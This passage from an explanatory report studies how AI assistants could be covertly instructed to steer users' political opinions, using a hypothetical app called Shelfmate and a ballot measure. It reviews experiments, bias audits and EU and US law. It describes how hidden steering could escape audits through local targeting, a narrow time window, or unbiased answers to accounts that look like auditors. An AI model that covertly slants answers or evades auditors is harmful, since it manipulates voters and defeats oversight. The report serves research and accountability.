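People in the covert group agreed slightly more than the control group that the assistant felt biased (by 0.12 points on a five-point scale) and that it was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points). They were also a little less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it. But they trusted it about as much as the other groups did, and sent about as many messages.

The open conversation raised the rating for "trying to persuade me" by 1.55 standard deviations compared with the chat about autumn, about twelve times as much as the covert remarks did. A provider could argue harder, but more users would notice the attempt to persuade them.

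These ratings don't show how many people worked out what the assistant was doing. The consent form also warned everyone that they might see persuasive material, which could have made them more suspicious of it than ordinary users, or more willing to accept it.

### The people assigned and the people reached

The 0.034 figure is an intention-to-treat estimate. It compares everyone assigned to the covert assistant with everyone who wasn't, whether or not the assistant ever mentioned basic income. If the researchers had instead compared people who saw the arguments with people who didn't, the groups would have differed in other ways. For example, people who often ask about money or unemployment may already be changing their minds about basic income for their own reasons.

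The intention-to-treat estimate is the right figure for a provider that wants to know how much a hidden instruction would change its users' opinions overall. To estimate the effect on the people who actually met an argument, Velez's team divided it by the increase in exposure:

effect on those reached = intention-to-treat effect ÷ increase in the share reached

0.034 ÷ 0.51 = about 0.07 standard deviations

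The 0.51 means that, among people who completed the final survey, the instruction caused a 51-percentage-point increase in the share who saw at least one argument for the side the researchers had assigned. It is lower than the 60% who saw any mention because some mentions did not argue for that side.

If about half the group never encountered the argument, the other half must account for the whole shift, so their average change must be about twice as large. This assumes the instruction had no effect on people who never encountered an argument for the assigned side. A half-hearted mention might have changed a few minds, in which case the estimate of 0.07 is slightly too high. The statistical uncertainty matters more, since the data are consistent with any value from zero to 0.136.

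### Why rarity is not the whole explanation

People who encountered the argument through covert steering moved 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for people who had the open conversation. So the small number of people who encountered the argument can't fully explain why the covert effect was small.

More exposure didn't seem to increase the covert effect either. The researchers used participants' conversations from before the experiment to predict how often the assistant would have a chance to persuade each of them. The third of participants with the most predicted chances had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. The effect was no larger in the first group, although fewer than two conversations in eight weeks is still very little exposure.

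The assistant's underlying models moved opinions more in a separate test. A single conversation about basic income shifted opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2, the assistant's default model, and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, which users could also choose.

Brevity is a better explanation. When the covert assistant brought up basic income, the sentences naming it typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 words on the subject in the open conversation. A passing remark in a discussion of a household budget also gives the user no reason to stop and think about government policy.

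Some of the effect had probably also worn off by the final survey. Among people who had a conversation with an opening in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations, twice the overall figure but still well below 0.36. The researchers did not assign people to have these late conversations, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Steering can change opinions even when it is secret, as Velez and colleagues found in a July pilot. They paid participants to discuss social media and mental health with an assistant, which they had secretly told either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided instruction told the assistant not to volunteer any harms and to look for favourable sources. It moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced instruction. The effect was 0.10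 after three weeks and had nearly disappeared after nine.

The pilot covered a different topic, and the team had not preregistered its analysis. But it suggests that hidden steering works much better when the user is already discussing the subject than when the assistant has to bring it up. Shelfmate would have that advantage when Rosa asks about Measure 4.

### Reach, uptake and effect

The total influence of a steered assistant depends on how many people use it, how many of them meet the argument, and how far the argument moves them:

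votes changed = reach × uptake × effect per person reached

Reach is the number of persuadable voters who use the assistant. Uptake is the share of them who encounter the argument. The last term is the share of those who encounter it whose votes change as a result.

Suppose 100,000 people will vote on Measure 4, and half of them support it. The Civic Party wants to turn supporters into opponents. If a fifth of the voters on each side use Shelfmate, it reaches 10,000 supporters.

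The basic income experiment suggests that passing remarks have an uptake of 51% and an effect of about two percentage points on those reached, since the one-point shift in the imaginary vote came from about half the group. One in six American chatbot users had asked about the election, which is a reasonable guess at uptake among people who ask about the measure directly. The open conversation moved the imaginary vote by 21 points. Hidden steering might achieve half of that, because the pilot's effect was about half as large and concealment also roughly halved the effect in the book-shopping experiment.

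| How supporters meet the argument | Uptake | Effect on those reached | Votes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing remarks, as in the experiment | 51% | 2 points | 102 |
| Passing remarks on a rarer subject | 5% | 2 points | 10 |
| Answers to direct questions | 1 in 6 | 10 points | 167 |

The first row may overstate the sponsor's gain, because it uses the uptake that researchers got by paying people to chat and nudging them towards economics. A city rent measure would probably come up less often, so the second row uses 5%, which is a guess. The first row is also very uncertain, because the experiment's results are compatible with anything from no votes to about 370.

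Direct questions change the most votes in this example, even though they reach only a third as many people as the remarks in the first row. If 167 people switch from yes to no, the gap between the two sides changes by 334 votes, or a third of a percentage point, which would decide only a very close contest.

The total could be smaller if the effect fades before people vote. In the British experiments, more than half of the effect had gone within a month, so a conversation in early October might have little influence by November. But some voters, like Rikki Powers in Baltimore, fill in their ballots while they are still talking to the assistant, before the effect has time to fade.

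*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates from simulations that chatbots could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The chatbot figures include the expense of getting people to talk to the chatbot, which a provider wouldn't have because its users are already there. At $100 each, though, the 167 votes in the last row would take less than $17,000 to win by traditional campaigning. A large company would be foolish to risk its reputation for that, but the owner of a small app or a consultant who plants web pages might be tempted.

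### Do the laboratory studies exaggerate the danger?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because in real life a chatbot can't make people sit through a political argument. In their own data, only 0.74% of conversations on the platform during the eight weeks concerned the midterms, and abortion and immigration came up even less often. People who do raise politics tend to follow it closely, and they are usually the hardest to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran their experiments in Britain, also note that few people may choose to have long, demanding political discussions with a chatbot. Vargiu and Nai add that voters in a real campaign also hear from the other side.

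The eight-week experiment also had advantages over a real attempt to steer opinions. The researchers picked a subject on which opinions should be easy to change, paid people to use the assistant, and changed the home page when too few of them saw the argument. They expect an even smaller effect on a polarised subject.

But the experiment could also understate how much a determined provider might change opinions. The researchers deliberately gave the assistant a mild instruction, did not train the models to be more persuasive, and did not plant biased sources for the assistant to find. Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks before the remarks began, so they may have trusted it less than one they had relied on for years.

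These limitations probably don't all matter equally. In the British experiments, researchers used a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies, which added 2.3 points for open models but only about 0.6 for the leading commercial ones. Extra training of that kind would not turn a passing remark into a powerful argument. A stronger instruction might do more, but the open conversation in the basic income experiment suggests that many more users would notice.

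The most important gap is that the experiment did not test steering about candidates or steering of people who ask how to vote. Its result is good evidence that a provider can't change many minds by adding a political opinion to conversations about something else. We can infer much less from it about what happens when Rosa asks Shelfmate to explain Measure 4, because she has chosen the subject, wants a full answer and may vote that evening.

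Voting advice could be more persuasive than an ordinary argument, because users would have less reason to resist something presented as applying their own values rather than changing them. This is a plausible guess, since the studies of voting advice looked at what chatbots recommend, not at whether voters follow it. For example, Atkinson and Saproza never showed Gemini's recommendations to the Germans in their sample.

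The closest evidence comes from the Massachusetts ballot measure, where the persuasion was open, and the social media pilot, where it was hidden but no vote was involved. Together, they make it plausible that a slanted answer could change the votes of several in every hundred people who ask about an obscure measure. The effect would probably be much smaller in a presidential race, where even open persuasion produced a gap of only about three points.

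## Whether users or outside auditors would notice

Rosa would probably not notice a slanted answer about Measure 4. An auditor who sent Shelfmate thousands of matched questions could find a consistent tilt, but might miss one that appeared only in her city in the last week before the vote. Even a successful audit would seldom show who caused the tilt. A short warning may help users more than their own vigilance, since one cut a chatbot's political influence by about half in recent experiments.

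### Why one user can't tell

Rosa asks Shelfmate about Measure 4 once and gets one answer. To recognise a political slant, she would have to know what Shelfmate told other people, or what it would have told her a month earlier. Checking the facts in the answer won't reveal the slant if they are all true.

Asking more questions would help little. Suppose she asks 20 political questions and Shelfmate favours the Civic Party's side 55% of the time. On average, 11 answers would favour that side, compared with 10 from an assistant that chose sides at random. But the random assistant would also give 11 or more such answers 41% of the time, compared with 59% for Shelfmate, so 11 out of 20 would be very weak evidence of a tilt.

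A user's own sense of bias isn't a reliable guide either. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had Americans discuss economics with ChatGPT. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think it was biased against their party. A short message alleging such bias made people in both parties more likely to see it, although ChatGPT had the same instructions in every conversation. People can also miss real steering, as most shoppers did in the book experiment and many users probably did in the eight-week one.

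### How an audit finds a tilt

An auditor avoids this problem by posing as many users who differ in only one respect. She might ask Shelfmate to explain Measure 4, posing first as a renter and then as a landlord, or ask for the weaknesses of the Civic Party's housing plan and then of its rival's. If the two prompts are otherwise identical, a consistent difference in the answers must come from the detail she changed.

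An auditor has to send each prompt many times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Researchers now mostly use other language models to record which side each answer favours, and check a sample by hand. They also need to record refusals separately, because these can affect one side more than the other, as GPT-5 Mini's did in Japan. The auditor then repeats the test over weeks or months to see whether the results change.

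The number of answers she needs depends on the size of the tilt. For a comparison of two conditions, such as renters and landlords, the usual formula is:

answers per condition = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of answers that favour one side in each condition. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% (5% significance), and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For 55% against 50%, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560.

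| Share favouring one side, compared with 50% | Answers needed per condition |
|---|---|
| 80% | 36 |
| 60% | 385 |
| 55% | 1,560 |
| 51% | 39,200 |

Halving the tilt roughly quadruples the number of answers the auditor needs. The formula assumes that the answers are independent. If Shelfmate gives nearly the same reply to the same prompt every time, she would learn little from 1,560 repetitions beyond how it answers that prompt, so she should vary the wording.

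### Treating users differently behind a balanced average

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with six models to test whether the models treated people differently according to their politics. In each conversation, a scripted user revealed a view, such as that abortion is wrong, over several messages of small talk. The user then asked a direct question, such as "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for a straight answer. Two AI judges scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). An answer that described both sides without endorsing a view counted as a refusal. The judges agreed 93.9% of the time. A human coder checked 700 of their classifications and was within one point of the judges on 78% of them.

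GPT-5.5 refused to answer questions about abortion 7% of the time, and its average answer ranged from 8.40 for liberal users to 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. Google's Gemma refused every user. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but in about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Grok 4.3 refused 85% of the time, and when it answered, its average fell from about 4 for strong liberals to almost 0 for strong conservatives.

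An audit that scored refusals as 5, the midpoint, would have made every model except GPT-5.5 look balanced. All six models tended to agree with the user about pineapple on pizza, so an inability to adapt doesn't explain their restraint on abortion. Most gave every user the same answer on climate change, but Grok's average fell from 9.64 to 6.78 when the user was strongly sceptical, on a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus. All six condemned Nazism, even when the user sympathised with it.

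Timoneda compared his saved Grok 3 conversations from February 2026 with Grok 4.3 conversations from July. The older model agreed with both sides when it answered. The newer one still agreed with conservatives but had stopped agreeing with liberals. With refusals scored as 5, the average score moved only from 5.10 to 4.72, so a simple bias score would have hidden most of the change. It is unknown whether xAI intended the change.

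These results show large differences more reliably than small ones. Each type of user had 50 conversations with each model on each topic, enough to detect a gap of about 26 percentage points between two types of user but not a gap of five or ten. Claude's average position on abortion is based on only 65 answers. The conversations also bypassed the companies' own apps, so they could not have revealed a political instruction in an app's system prompt.

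### Following the answers through an election

The largest audit so far followed 12 models through the 2024 presidential campaign. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) at Stanford and MIT wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, some beginning with a phrase such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". They sent most of the questions almost daily from July to November and collected more than 16 million answers, according to Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*.

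To compare so many answers, the researchers converted each into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how far apart the lists were. Every model's answers varied with the user's stated identity, Google's Gemini most and OpenAI's GPT models least. This method measures how much an answer changed but not which side the change favored, so a model that gave a Democrat and a Republican equally fair answers about different issues would also appear sensitive to identity.

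The daily record showed sudden shifts on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The last matched an announced update to GPT-4o. Cen and colleagues couldn't explain the first two, although the change of 3 September appeared in several models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The two companies are unlikely to have changed their models together, so the cause may have been something in the researchers' own set-up. The shifts the researchers illustrate were slight. For example, a refusal to predict the result began with an apology only after 3 September. But the shifts would have been hard to date from a weekly or monthly audit.

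The project cost $33,482, plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google. A university can afford to spend that much to study a presidential race, but probably no one will spend it to study a city rent measure.

### The Washington Post's test

In 2026 the Washington Post asked six models short political questions and sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* give the results:

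| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

GPT-5.5's 3% was a single answer, which implies that each model answered only about thirty questions. That is plenty to distinguish GPT-5.5 from Gemini, but Grok's left-leaning and right-leaning totals differ by about two answers, which could easily be chance. The test also covered only short answers, as Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* points out, and these leave little room for a second point of view.

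Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises the conservative principles of its model, Arya. Arya still leaned left, so even a company that wants a particular slant may not get it. The Decoder suspects deliberate interference in one of Grok's answers, because Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights that matched Elon Musk's. The suspicion is reasonable, but one matching answer is weak evidence that someone instructed Grok to give it.

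### How the companies test themselves

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test based on 1,350 pairs of requests. One request might ask for an essay defending Democratic health policy and the other for one defending Republican health policy. A model passes if it helps with both in similar depth and with similarly strong evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 95% and 96% for two newer Claude models.

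Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, which is a conflict of interest. However, GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5's judgments of even-handedness 92% of the time, more often than human graders agreed with one another (85%), and two competitors scored higher than Claude. The comparison between companies is less reliable, because Anthropic tested Claude with its system prompt but GPT-5 and Gemini without one.

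This test would probably miss the steering the Civic Party wants from Shelfmate. A model could write equally good essays for and against rent control and still put the costs first when Rosa asks what Measure 4 does. Within its usage policy, Anthropic also lets businesses that build on Claude give it a political slant, so a good score for Claude doesn't show that every app that runs on it is even-handed.

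OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses prompts that are closer to ordinary questions. The company wrote roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model marked answers down for dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as its own, covering one side more fully, or refusing without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% better than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal prompts biased the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

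OpenAI's evaluation left out answers that rely on web search, which is how sites posing as local news got into ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the midterms, mentions the evaluation but gives no new scores.

The company also applied its test to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That total includes answers on nonpolitical subjects such as recipes and computer code. If 3.9% of conversations are political, as Zu found across several assistants, fewer than about one in 390 political answers showed signs of bias. People were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025, so there could still be as many as 1.8 million such answers a week.

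Both companies had political reasons to publish good results. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic promoted its neutrality while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI".

### What counts as neutral

The Post found that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers gave only one side, while OpenAI had found hardly any bias in GPT-5's real conversations. Grok's results vary just as much. It scored 96% for even-handedness in Anthropic's test, leaned slightly left in the Post's and favoured conservatives in Timoneda's. It mostly tilted right in an audit by the company Forum AI, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Different questions and model versions explain some of this, but the auditors also measured different things.

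| Audit | What counts as neutral |
|---|---|
| Washington Post | Giving both left-leaning and right-leaning arguments |
| Anthropic | Helping equally well with opposite requests |
| OpenAI | Covering both sides fairly, without opinions, loaded language or needless refusals |
| Timoneda | A middle position on contested questions and the consensus on settled ones, whoever is asking |
| Cen and colleagues | No standard; they measured change |

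Suppose Rosa asks whether rents should be capped, and Shelfmate lists the arguments on each side without choosing between them. The Post would count that as balanced, but Timoneda would count it as a refusal. If Shelfmate declined to discuss the subject, OpenAI would probably count that as bias. Even graders with the same instructions can disagree. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but hadn't done what the user asked.

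The harder disagreement is over which questions have a right answer. The Decoder objects to the Post's method because some right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so requiring both sides could make answers less accurate. Timoneda treats climate change as settled and abortion as contested, a division few scientists would dispute. Rent control is harder to classify. DiGiuseppe and Robison call belief in its benefits a misconception because most academic economists reject it. By that standard, an evenly balanced explanation of Measure 4 would make the cap look better than it is, so an accurate one would lean against it. But a renter could accept everything the economists say about new building and still vote for the cap because she wants to stay in her flat.

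Auditors can also compare a chatbot's answers with public opinion. The Decoder notes that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes giving chatbots political quizzes, including one from Pew that compares the results with those of the wider population. But majorities can be wrong about facts, and results depend on the test used. Timoneda cites one study in which 25 of 26 models scored as left-libertarian on a popular quiz, and another in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

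Anthropic concedes that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias", which is a serious problem for anyone trying to certify an assistant as neutral. It matters less to someone looking for covert steering, who can compare the assistant's answers across users and over time. If Shelfmate puts the costs first only for renters, or only since October, its owner has a difference to explain under any definition. But if the tilt has been the same for everyone since launch, the auditor has no untilted answers to compare it with and has to choose a standard.

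### What defeats an outside audit

Personalisation is hard to audit because the auditor's accounts have no chat history. Timoneda's scripted users could reveal a political view within a conversation, but not through two years of questions about rent, work and children. Cen's team decided against testing the chatbot apps partly because it was then hard to stop earlier chats from affecting later answers, and the researchers would have needed new accounts every day. The apps also limited how many questions they could ask.

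Steering in one place is even easier to miss. Suppose a provider makes 80% of answers favour one side in a single state, while answers in the other 49 states split evenly. An auditor who sampled all the states equally would see an average of 50.6%, and would need about 109,000 answers per condition to distinguish that from 50%. If she knew which state to test, she would need only 36 per condition. Testing every state separately would take far fewer answers in total, but at 5% significance she should expect two or three false alarms among the 50. If the steering lasted only for the final week before an election, she would have no time to investigate them.

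Frequent updates also remove evidence. Timoneda could compare two versions of Grok only because he had kept the old conversations, and nobody can now put new questions to Grok 3. An auditor who hears a complaint in November about answers given in October may find that the model has changed. Chara Podimata, one of Cen's co-authors, told Kulp that researchers should repeat such studies at every American election, which would at least provide a record for comparison.

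Outside auditors see an assistant's answers but not its instructions or logs, so they can't tell whether a political tilt came from training, the system prompt or a filter, or count how many real users saw it. A dishonest provider could also recognise accounts that send thousands of similar questions and give them unbiased answers.

### What inside access would add

Someone with access to the system prompt could test in an afternoon whether a suspicious line causes a political tilt, by running the same questions with and without the line and checking whether the tilt disappears. Software and payment records could then show who was responsible. An outside audit might never establish the cause. The public learned of the edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025 only because xAI disclosed it.

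Logs of real conversations would help auditors detect personalised and local steering, since they show what Shelfmate told renters in Rosa's city rather than what it tells a new account. OpenAI's estimate from real traffic shows that a company can run such a check, though nobody outside can verify the result. Reading people's political conversations is a serious intrusion, so it would be better for the company to run the auditor's test on its own servers and share only the totals.

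Inside access is less decisive when the bias is in the model itself, because there is no instruction in the prompt to remove. An investigator could still read the rules for grading answers during training and compare successive versions of the model. But she would depend on the company to show her everything, which is one argument for requiring audits by law.

### Whether warnings protect people

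A warning might make users harder to steer even if they can't recognise steering. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested this in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the second. The model usually argued against the participant's view. Before the conversation, some participants read a single paragraph explaining that language models can make unintentional mistakes, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

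Without the warning, people's opinions moved by about 8 points out of 100. The warning reduced that change by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. In the second experiment, also telling some people which position the model would argue for gave no measurable extra protection. Their general trust in AI did not fall significantly.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's results are less comforting. Their 2,144 participants each held a belief that most academic economists reject, and ChatGPT tried to talk them out of it while staying truthful. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's leading politicians. This warning cut persuasion by 28%, and the share who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. Participants who saw the warning stayed engaged, writing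 more and arguing back more.

The warning helped people hold on to beliefs that most economists consider mistaken. A campaign could use the same tactic against an honest assistant by telling its supporters that the chatbot is biased toward the other side. DiGiuseppe and Robison also found that the warning slightly reduced trust in AI chatbots generally. A message that mentioned bias without naming a party, and added that AI companies try to correct it, reduced persuasion significantly less.

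Orchinik and Rand's paragraph leaves out the partisan accusation, which may be why it damaged trust less. But the chatbot in their experiments was always trying to persuade, so they couldn't test whether the warning also makes people discount a fair answer. In the book experiment, a warning and labels together had no statistically significant effect on what people chose.

If the paragraph worked as well on votes as on opinions, direct questions in the earlier Measure 4 example might change about 87 votes instead of 167. But a provider that steers in secret has no reason to show it to users. Schools, newspapers or election offices would have to teach the lesson instead, perhaps weeks before a voter opens the app. Orchinik and Rand's participants read the paragraph just before talking to the model, so the lesson may work less well after a delay.

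## When hidden steering counts as political advertising or a campaign contribution

A provider that secretly steers its users has no reason to label its answers unless the law requires it. In the European Union, a provider paid by a party to slant its answers almost certainly has to label them as political advertising, but one that slants them because of its own views probably doesn't. American federal law also depends on who paid and whether a campaign was involved, and it doesn't cover a city ballot measure like Measure 4.

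### What Europe treats as political advertising

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) sets disclosure rules for all member states. It took full effect on 10 October 2025, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025). It covers both local and national votes, so it would apply to Rosa if she lived in a European city and Measure 4 were a local referendum.

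A message must meet two conditions to count as political advertising. The first concerns how it is published. It must be the kind of message people normally pay to publish, come from an organisation's own "in-house activities", or belong to a series of linked adverts under one contract.

A message can meet the second condition through its source or its aim. It meets the condition if it comes from a "political actor", such as a party or candidate, or from someone acting for one, unless it is purely private or purely commercial. It also meets the condition if it is "liable and designed to influence" a vote or a law-making process, whoever is behind it.

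The words "liable and designed" matter most when no party is involved. The regulation's preamble calls for "a clear and substantial link" between the message and its potential to influence the vote. To find one, regulators look at the message's content, sponsor, language, timing, audience, objective and means of distribution. The design has to be evident from such factors, and regulators can't infer the link solely from the message's actual effect.

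The definition does not cover an unintended lean, because nobody designed it. An audit showing only that Shelfmate tilts against Measure 4 would not be enough to show design. The audit could help if it showed that the tilt appeared only in Rosa's city and only in the month before the vote, since timing and audience both count as evidence of design. The hidden line in the system prompt would be better evidence.

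The European Commission published its final *Guidelines to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* on 8 October 2025. Osborne Clarke says they contain practical examples and a set of questions for deciding whether something is a political advert. Many examples also appear in the consultation draft, *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025). The draft carries less weight than the final version, and the EU's Court of Justice can overrule the Commission's interpretation in either document.

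### Whether one answer to one user is a message

The regulation doesn't define "message", and many of its rules best suit a fixed advert that many people see. For example, publishers will have to put each online political advert in a public European database within 72 hours, once the database is running. Shelfmate writes a new answer for every user, so its provider might have to file thousands of slightly different adverts about Measure 4. The provider could also argue that a private reply is more like a phone call. The preamble excludes calls and text messages unless someone is providing a political advertising service through them.

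The arguments for counting hidden steering as political advertising are better. The definition covers messages published "by any means", and the targeting rules cover adverts sent to "a specific person". The preamble also lists sponsored search results, promotion in rankings and product placement as forms of political advertising. The Civic Party's instruction to Shelfmate resembles all three.

The question is untested, but a court could treat the paid instruction as the advertising and each answer as a separate advert. It would probably be reluctant to let a sponsor escape the rules by having a model reword the advert for each reader, especially since the preamble warns against artificial arrangements that get round the transparency duties.

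### When a book recommendation is a political advert

The exception for commercial messages protects a political actor only if the message is *purely* commercial. The preamble gives messages about a politician's business activities as a likely example, so a mayor who owns a bakery can advertise bread. The Civic Party isn't trying to sell books when it pays Shelfmate to rank books against rent control first, so its payment would be for political advertising even if the recommendation never mentioned the referendum. Nobody would have to show that a book could change a vote.

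The result may differ if a book publisher pays. A publisher is not normally a political actor, so a regulator would have to show that the recommendation was both liable to influence the vote and designed to do so. According to the preamble, companies may use social causes to sell products, but the regulation still applies to commercial advertising that meets this test. A publisher that promotes all its housing titles throughout the year is probably just selling books. That would be harder to believe if it paid to promote only its titles against rent control, only in Rosa's city and only in the weeks before the vote.

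The publisher could reply that a book recommendation isn't liable to influence a referendum, and the evidence for such an effect is weak. But the preamble refers to the message's potential to influence the vote, so a regulator probably wouldn't need to measure how many votes changed. Favouring a coffee chain because its owner supports the Civic Party would be a much weaker case, since it's hard to see a clear and substantial link between a coffee recommendation and the vote.

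A party could also use a publisher as a front. The law defines the sponsor as whoever requested the advert or had it published on their behalf, so the party would remain responsible. Shelfmate's provider has to ask its advertisers whether their adverts are political and demand a correction if the answer is obviously wrong. It doesn't have to investigate every plausible answer, so a careful front might deceive it.

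### Who has to label the answer

In the paid scenario, Shelfmate's provider would have to attach a prominent label to each slanted answer. The label would identify the answer as a political advert, name the Civic Party as its sponsor and mention the referendum. It would also link to a notice with details such as the amount paid, the source of the money and the length of the campaign. Steering under such a label would no longer be covert, though it might still work, as it did in the book experiment.

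The outcome is very different in the owner scenario, because the labelling rules apply only to political advertising *services*, which people normally provide for payment. An organisation promoting its own views is engaged in an in-house activity, and under the preamble only the targeting rules apply to that. In an example from the Commission's draft, a candidate who writes and posts her own social media messages doesn't need to disclose anything. By the same reasoning, Shelfmate's owner could secretly slant its explanation of Measure 4 without labelling it, even if Rosa pays a subscription, because she is paying for an assistant rather than a political message.

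Even the targeting rules might not apply if the owner could claim one of the regulation's exemptions for opinion. One covers political views that people express in a personal capacity, which hardly fits a product that gives the same view to everyone who asks. The other covers content under "editorial responsibility", unless a third party pays for it. A newspaper can clearly use this exemption for its editorials, but nobody has settled whether a company has editorial responsibility for an answer that reaches Rosa without an editor reading it first.

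It is also unclear whether the labelling rules cover a free favour to the party. If the Civic Party asked the owner to slant Shelfmate's answers and paid nothing, the owner would be acting for a political actor. The rules cover services that are "normally" paid for, so they might apply if Shelfmate usually sold such promotion. Payment can also be in kind. The Commission's draft treats influencers' posts about a proposed law as paid when the influencers receive a free trip to Brussels in return.

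In the planted scenario, a consultant with a paying client provides a political advertising service and has to label all forty web pages. Publishing them as neutral housing guides breaks the rules. But labelling them might not help Rosa. The law requires labels that stay in place when other people pass an advert on, but Shelfmate might leave the label out when it summarises the page.

Shelfmate's provider would probably not be responsible for this. Under the Commission's draft, a social network isn't providing a political advertising service when it merely hosts an influencer's paid post and nobody pays the network to carry it. That exemption may not cover Shelfmate, because an assistant that rewrites a page does more than host it. But if nobody has paid the provider, it is hard to argue that the provider is selling political advertising. The preamble also rules out any general duty for online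 services to monitor political content.

### Memory, foreign sponsors and fines

Unlike the rules on labelling, the rules on targeting also cover in-house activities. A company can use personal data to choose who sees a political advert online only if it collected the data from the person concerned and has that person's explicit consent to this particular use. Even with consent, it can't build profiles from sensitive data such as political opinions.

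Suppose Shelfmate's owner slants its answers only for users who seem likely to support the rent cap. A note that Rosa rents her flat isn't sensitive data in itself, but the preamble treats guessing someone's political beliefs from ordinary data as profiling with sensitive data. Using her tenancy to guess how she will vote would therefore probably be illegal. Sending voting reminders only to opponents of rent caps could break the same rule. If Shelfmate gave the same slanted answer to everyone who asked, it probably wouldn't be targeting anyone.

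In the three months before a vote, companies also can't sell political advertising services for that vote to most sponsors from outside the EU. This would stop a foreign government from openly buying favourable answers. It wouldn't stop an American company from slanting its own assistant, because the company wouldn't be buying a service from anyone.

Member states set the fines, which can reach 6% of a company's annual income, budget or worldwide turnover. For an app with a turnover of €10 million, the maximum would be €600,000, far more than the cost of winning the votes in the earlier Measure 4 example by ordinary campaigning. Breaking the targeting rules can lead to fines under EU data protection law of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Violations in the last month before a vote count as particularly serious.

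National authorities can also demand documents from sponsors and advertising providers, and inspect the providers' premises or ask a court to order an inspection. Such access could reveal a hidden instruction and the payment for it. In the last month before a vote, larger providers have 48 hours to answer requests for information. However, these powers target providers of political advertising services, so an owner who slants an assistant in-house could dispute whether they apply.

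### What American federal law covers

The Federal Election Campaign Act defines a contribution as a gift of money or "anything of value" made to influence an election for federal office, and an expenditure as spending for the same purpose. The Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants stricter enforcement, sets out these definitions in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Measure 4 is not an election for federal office, so state and local rules would govern how campaigns report spending on it.

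Federal law would apply if the hidden instruction favoured the Civic Party's candidate for Congress. If the candidate's campaign paid full market price for the slanted answers, it would be buying advertising and would have to report the payment. Shelfmate's provider would then not be making a contribution.

A discount would change that. If the provider charged the campaign $10,000 for promotion that it would sell to anyone else for $50,000, the $40,000 difference would be an in-kind contribution, which corporations can't make to federal candidates. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Federal Election Campaigns* (2023) notes that a knowing and wilful violation involving $25,000 or more in a year can lead to five years in prison.

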